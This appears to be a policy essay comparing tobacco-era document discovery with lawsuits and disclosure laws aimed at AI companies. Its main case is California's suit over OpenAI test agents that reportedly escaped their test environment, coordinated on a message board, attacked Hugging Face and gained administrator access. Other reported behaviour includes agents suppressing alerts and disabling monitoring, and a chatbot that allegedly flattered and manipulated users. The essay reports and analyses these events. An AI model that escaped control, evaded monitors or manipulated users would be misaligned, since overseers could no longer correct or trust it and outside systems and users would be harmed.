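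On May 18 a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, so neither she nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. DW reported that the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

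As in *Cipollone*, other people could use the evidence even though the plaintiff got nothing. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a group of more than 50 organizations asked California's attorney general to reopen his 2025 agreement with OpenAI because of what the trial was revealing. But the judge had kept the risk of human extinction out of the trial, so neither side had much reason to introduce test results. Large parts of the depositions stayed sealed, and papers the parties exchanged but never filed generally remained private.

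### Copyright suits and deleted datasets

Authors and publishers have obtained more candid internal messages than Musk did, though on a narrower subject. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, messages unsealed in January 2025 showed Meta employees discussing whether to train models on books from LibGen, a pirate library. One engineer wrote that downloading the books on a company laptop did not feel right. Judge Vince Chhabria had criticized Meta's request for secrecy, saying the company wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets.

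In 2022, before authors sued it for copyright infringement in New York, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books from LibGen. It told the court that it had stopped using them, but later argued that its reasons for deleting them were privileged. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI could not give a reason and then keep the evidence about that reason secret. She also ordered it to produce many of its employees' messages about the deletion, which she found had never been privileged because nobody in them was asking for or giving legal advice.

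Wang did not need to find evidence of fraud, as some tobacco judges had, because OpenAI had created much of the problem by explaining its actions. Her order was not final. OpenAI said it would appeal, and a district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's decision.

These suits have revealed almost nothing about whether AI systems are safe, since the plaintiffs wanted payment for their books. They do show that courts can obtain workplace chat messages, where employees often write more freely than in formal reports. But a settlement can end a case without making any documents public. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, the settlement required it to destroy its pirated copies but not to publish its internal documents, which Minnesota's settlement had required of the cigarette makers.

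### Suits over harm to chatbot users

Lawyers for people harmed by chatbots have alleged that a company ignored its own warnings, which is closer to what happened in the tobacco industry. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes suits filed that November on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users.

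In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Its ten counts include negligence, product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. By November at least eight states were suing the company over harm to users.

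A user who sues can often read the chats that allegedly caused the harm before getting anything from the company. In a 2026 case in San Francisco, a plaintiff called Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Chats can show what a product did to one person, whereas a smoker could not learn much about a cigarette's design by smoking it. But plaintiffs need discovery to find out whether managers had seen the same behavior in testing.

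The allegations about internal warnings are therefore only leads so far. A private plaintiff may also settle before anyone publishes the evidence. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to young people on undisclosed terms.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The suit is the closest parallel to the state tobacco suits. Like Minnesota, California is using consumer law to challenge what a company knew and what it told the public. California also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

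The suit centers on the break-in at Hugging Face in July. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape, and missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

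According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. In another attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

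Much of this was public before the state sued. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the figures for the message board and the attack, and OpenAI issued its own report. Bonta quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. Minnesota's lawyers in the tobacco case also started with what insiders and earlier cases had revealed.

OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and a company may have good reason to delay publication while it investigates. But without the state's investigation, outsiders would have had no way of knowing how incomplete the public list was.

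Bonta had obtained this without a lawsuit. He opened his investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on September 30. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. That resembles the cigarette companies' first offer to Minnesota, to hand over only what they had already produced elsewhere.

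However, Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving that subpoena. Minnesota took sixteen months just to get the cigarette companies' indexes, so OpenAI's slow start could reflect ordinary legal bargaining as well as obstruction. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. He also objected that the state is singling out OpenAI for something every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it does not explain why more than 50 incidents were missing from the public list.

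### What discovery could reach, and when

If the case survives OpenAI's early challenges, the state can ask for records of every incident, including what each agent did and which alarms went off. It can demand messages from before July about weaknesses in the test environment, and drafts of safety reports that show what the company removed. It can also question people under oath. Obvious witnesses would include David Robinson, who led the writing of those reports, and the three safety researchers OpenAI fired.

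OpenAI will probably claim privilege for some of this, especially for reviews that its lawyers directed after the attack. The state would then have to separate legal advice from ordinary engineering records. This should be easier for logs than for memos, because software generated the logs before any lawyer was involved.

The tobacco precedent suggests a discouragingly long wait for documents. Minnesota sued in August 1994 and settled in May 1998, the year the public got access to the documents from its case. At the same pace, the documents from California's case would become public in about August 2030. Musk's federal case moved faster, from filing in August 2024 to trial in April 2026. A California trial on that schedule would begin around July 2028. By either date, the models that attacked Hugging Face would probably be long out of use. The files could still show how managers weighed a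 warning against a deadline, which matters for later models too.

Obtaining documents in a lawsuit does not guarantee that the public will see them. California's court rules presume that papers filed to decide a case are public, but that presumption does not cover papers attached to discovery disputes. Reporters followed the Minnesota case largely through such attachments. Bonta has requested penalties, the return of money and profits, and orders to stop the alleged conduct. To create a public archive, he would probably have to insist on one in a settlement, as Hubert Humphrey did in Minnesota.

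He may not have Humphrey's financial leverage. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, less than the fines American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson paid over missing documents. Courts can instead count misleading statements or the people who received them, which could greatly increase the total. An order restricting how OpenAI tests models may put more pressure on the company than the penalties would.

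Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement. He signed it when he approved the company's restructuring in 2025, and it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the attack, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

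### Duties to report without a lawsuit

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose information whether or not anyone sues. Cigarette companies in the 1950s had no general duty to tell the government what their laboratories found.

| | What companies must publish | What they must give officials | Deadline for reporting an incident | In force |
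|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used for training | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

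The public sees only part of what AI companies record and report. Under California's SB 53, a company can black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. That description works somewhat like a privilege log, since it shows that something is missing. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries of them, starting in 2027. European officials must also protect the confidential information they receive.

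SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report it, although agents that slip past their monitors might meet the deception criterion. The law may therefore not require companies to report the kind of near-accident that gives the earliest warning.

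### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay of about three months matters even when little damage follows. During that time, the people running the portal could not look for the weakness the agent had used, check what else it had touched, or warn other agencies. The attack on Hugging Face came only a month after the breach. Earlier notice might not have prevented that attack, since the target and method could have been quite different, but it would have given a government reason to ask OpenAI about its tests before July.

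Stricter deadlines might not have helped. Both American laws count time from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until the victim told it. A company with poor monitoring can meet its deadline and still report long after the incident. California's law requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the victim, so an Australian agency might not have been told even if OpenAI had reported on time. Requiring companies to notify the owner of the affected system would be more useful in a case like this.

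Three months is very fast by the tobacco industry's standards, and so short a delay would hardly have mattered with cigarettes. It can matter a great deal with AI, because an agent can attack a new target within days.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can sometimes read material that the public cannot. Anthropic argued in a report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed this argument in October. METR had access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report.

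METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it attributed that level mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the reassurance may no longer hold as the models become more capable.

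The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest case so far of outside access changing an assessment of an AI company's safety. Anthropic may have withheld the examples because details of how models evade monitoring could help someone misuse them, rather than to make itself look better. Whatever the reason, people who read only the public version would have formed too favorable a view.

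Several of these disputes center on monitoring. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. An outsider judging these monitors needs to see the cases they missed, and a company is unlikely to publish all of them.

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can refuse next time. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. Such arrangements can work much faster than discovery, and METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that invited reviewers can still be critical. But reviewers without legal powers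 cannot make a company hand over the files it most wants to keep private. The special master in Minnesota could read such files because a court had appointed him.

### How AI differs from tobacco

A lawsuit may come too late for AI, since a single failure could injure many people at once. Warnings from employees and laws that require reports before anyone is hurt are therefore more useful. Litigation can still be useful when the state doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue. California didn't, because its consumer and nuisance laws let it act against a danger to the public.

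AI companies also keep far more detailed records than the cigarette makers did. A log can record each step an agent took, and lawyers can search it without spending years on an index. In the New York copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. By comparison, the whole Minnesota tobacco collection was 35 million pages. In principle, lawyers could use discovery to reconstruct an AI incident much more fully than they could a tobacco company's experiment in Cologne.

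But digital records are also easy to lose. An AI company could erase logs as Philip Morris erased emails, and an employee can describe a deleted log but usually cannot restore it. This is a reason to take legal action early, since a judge can order a company to keep its records long before deciding who should see them. AI agents could also interfere with record-keeping, a problem that no tobacco case had. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone recounts. Records of the worst incidents could therefore be incomplete even if no employee deleted anything.

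The tobacco papers embarrassed companies and exposed them to lawsuits, but hardly anyone could use them to hurt people. Publishing all of an AI company's files would be reckless because they may include the model itself, instructions for attacking computer systems, or tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and others could have learned to do the same from a full log. These risks are a reason to prefer review by regulators, court-appointed reviewers and groups like METR, who can read dangerous material without releasing it, to large anonymous leaks or an archive as open as the one at UCSF.

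It also gives companies a better excuse for secrecy than the tobacco industry had. A judge who is not an expert may struggle to tell a dangerous file from one that is only embarrassing. Sorting documents by category, as the Minnesota court did, could help. A court might keep the technical details of an attack secret but release the number of incidents, their dates and managers' responses.

AI companies already publish a great deal, including safety policies, test results and accounts of their own failures. This leaves less for a leak to reveal, but it also lets plaintiffs check the companies' promises against their conduct. Bonta's case depends heavily on comparing what OpenAI said about monitoring with what it did, much as Minnesota compared the 1954 "Frank Statement" with the tobacco companies' research.

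A company that sees its own disclosures quoted against it may decide to publish less. OpenAI's 27 published incidents could be compared with the figure of 80 only because OpenAI had published a list. Courts could reduce this problem by counting honest disclosure in a company's favor when they set penalties. Mandatory reporting would help more, because a company would no longer gain by staying silent. California's present law leaves companies much of the choice about whether to report incidents in which nobody is injured.
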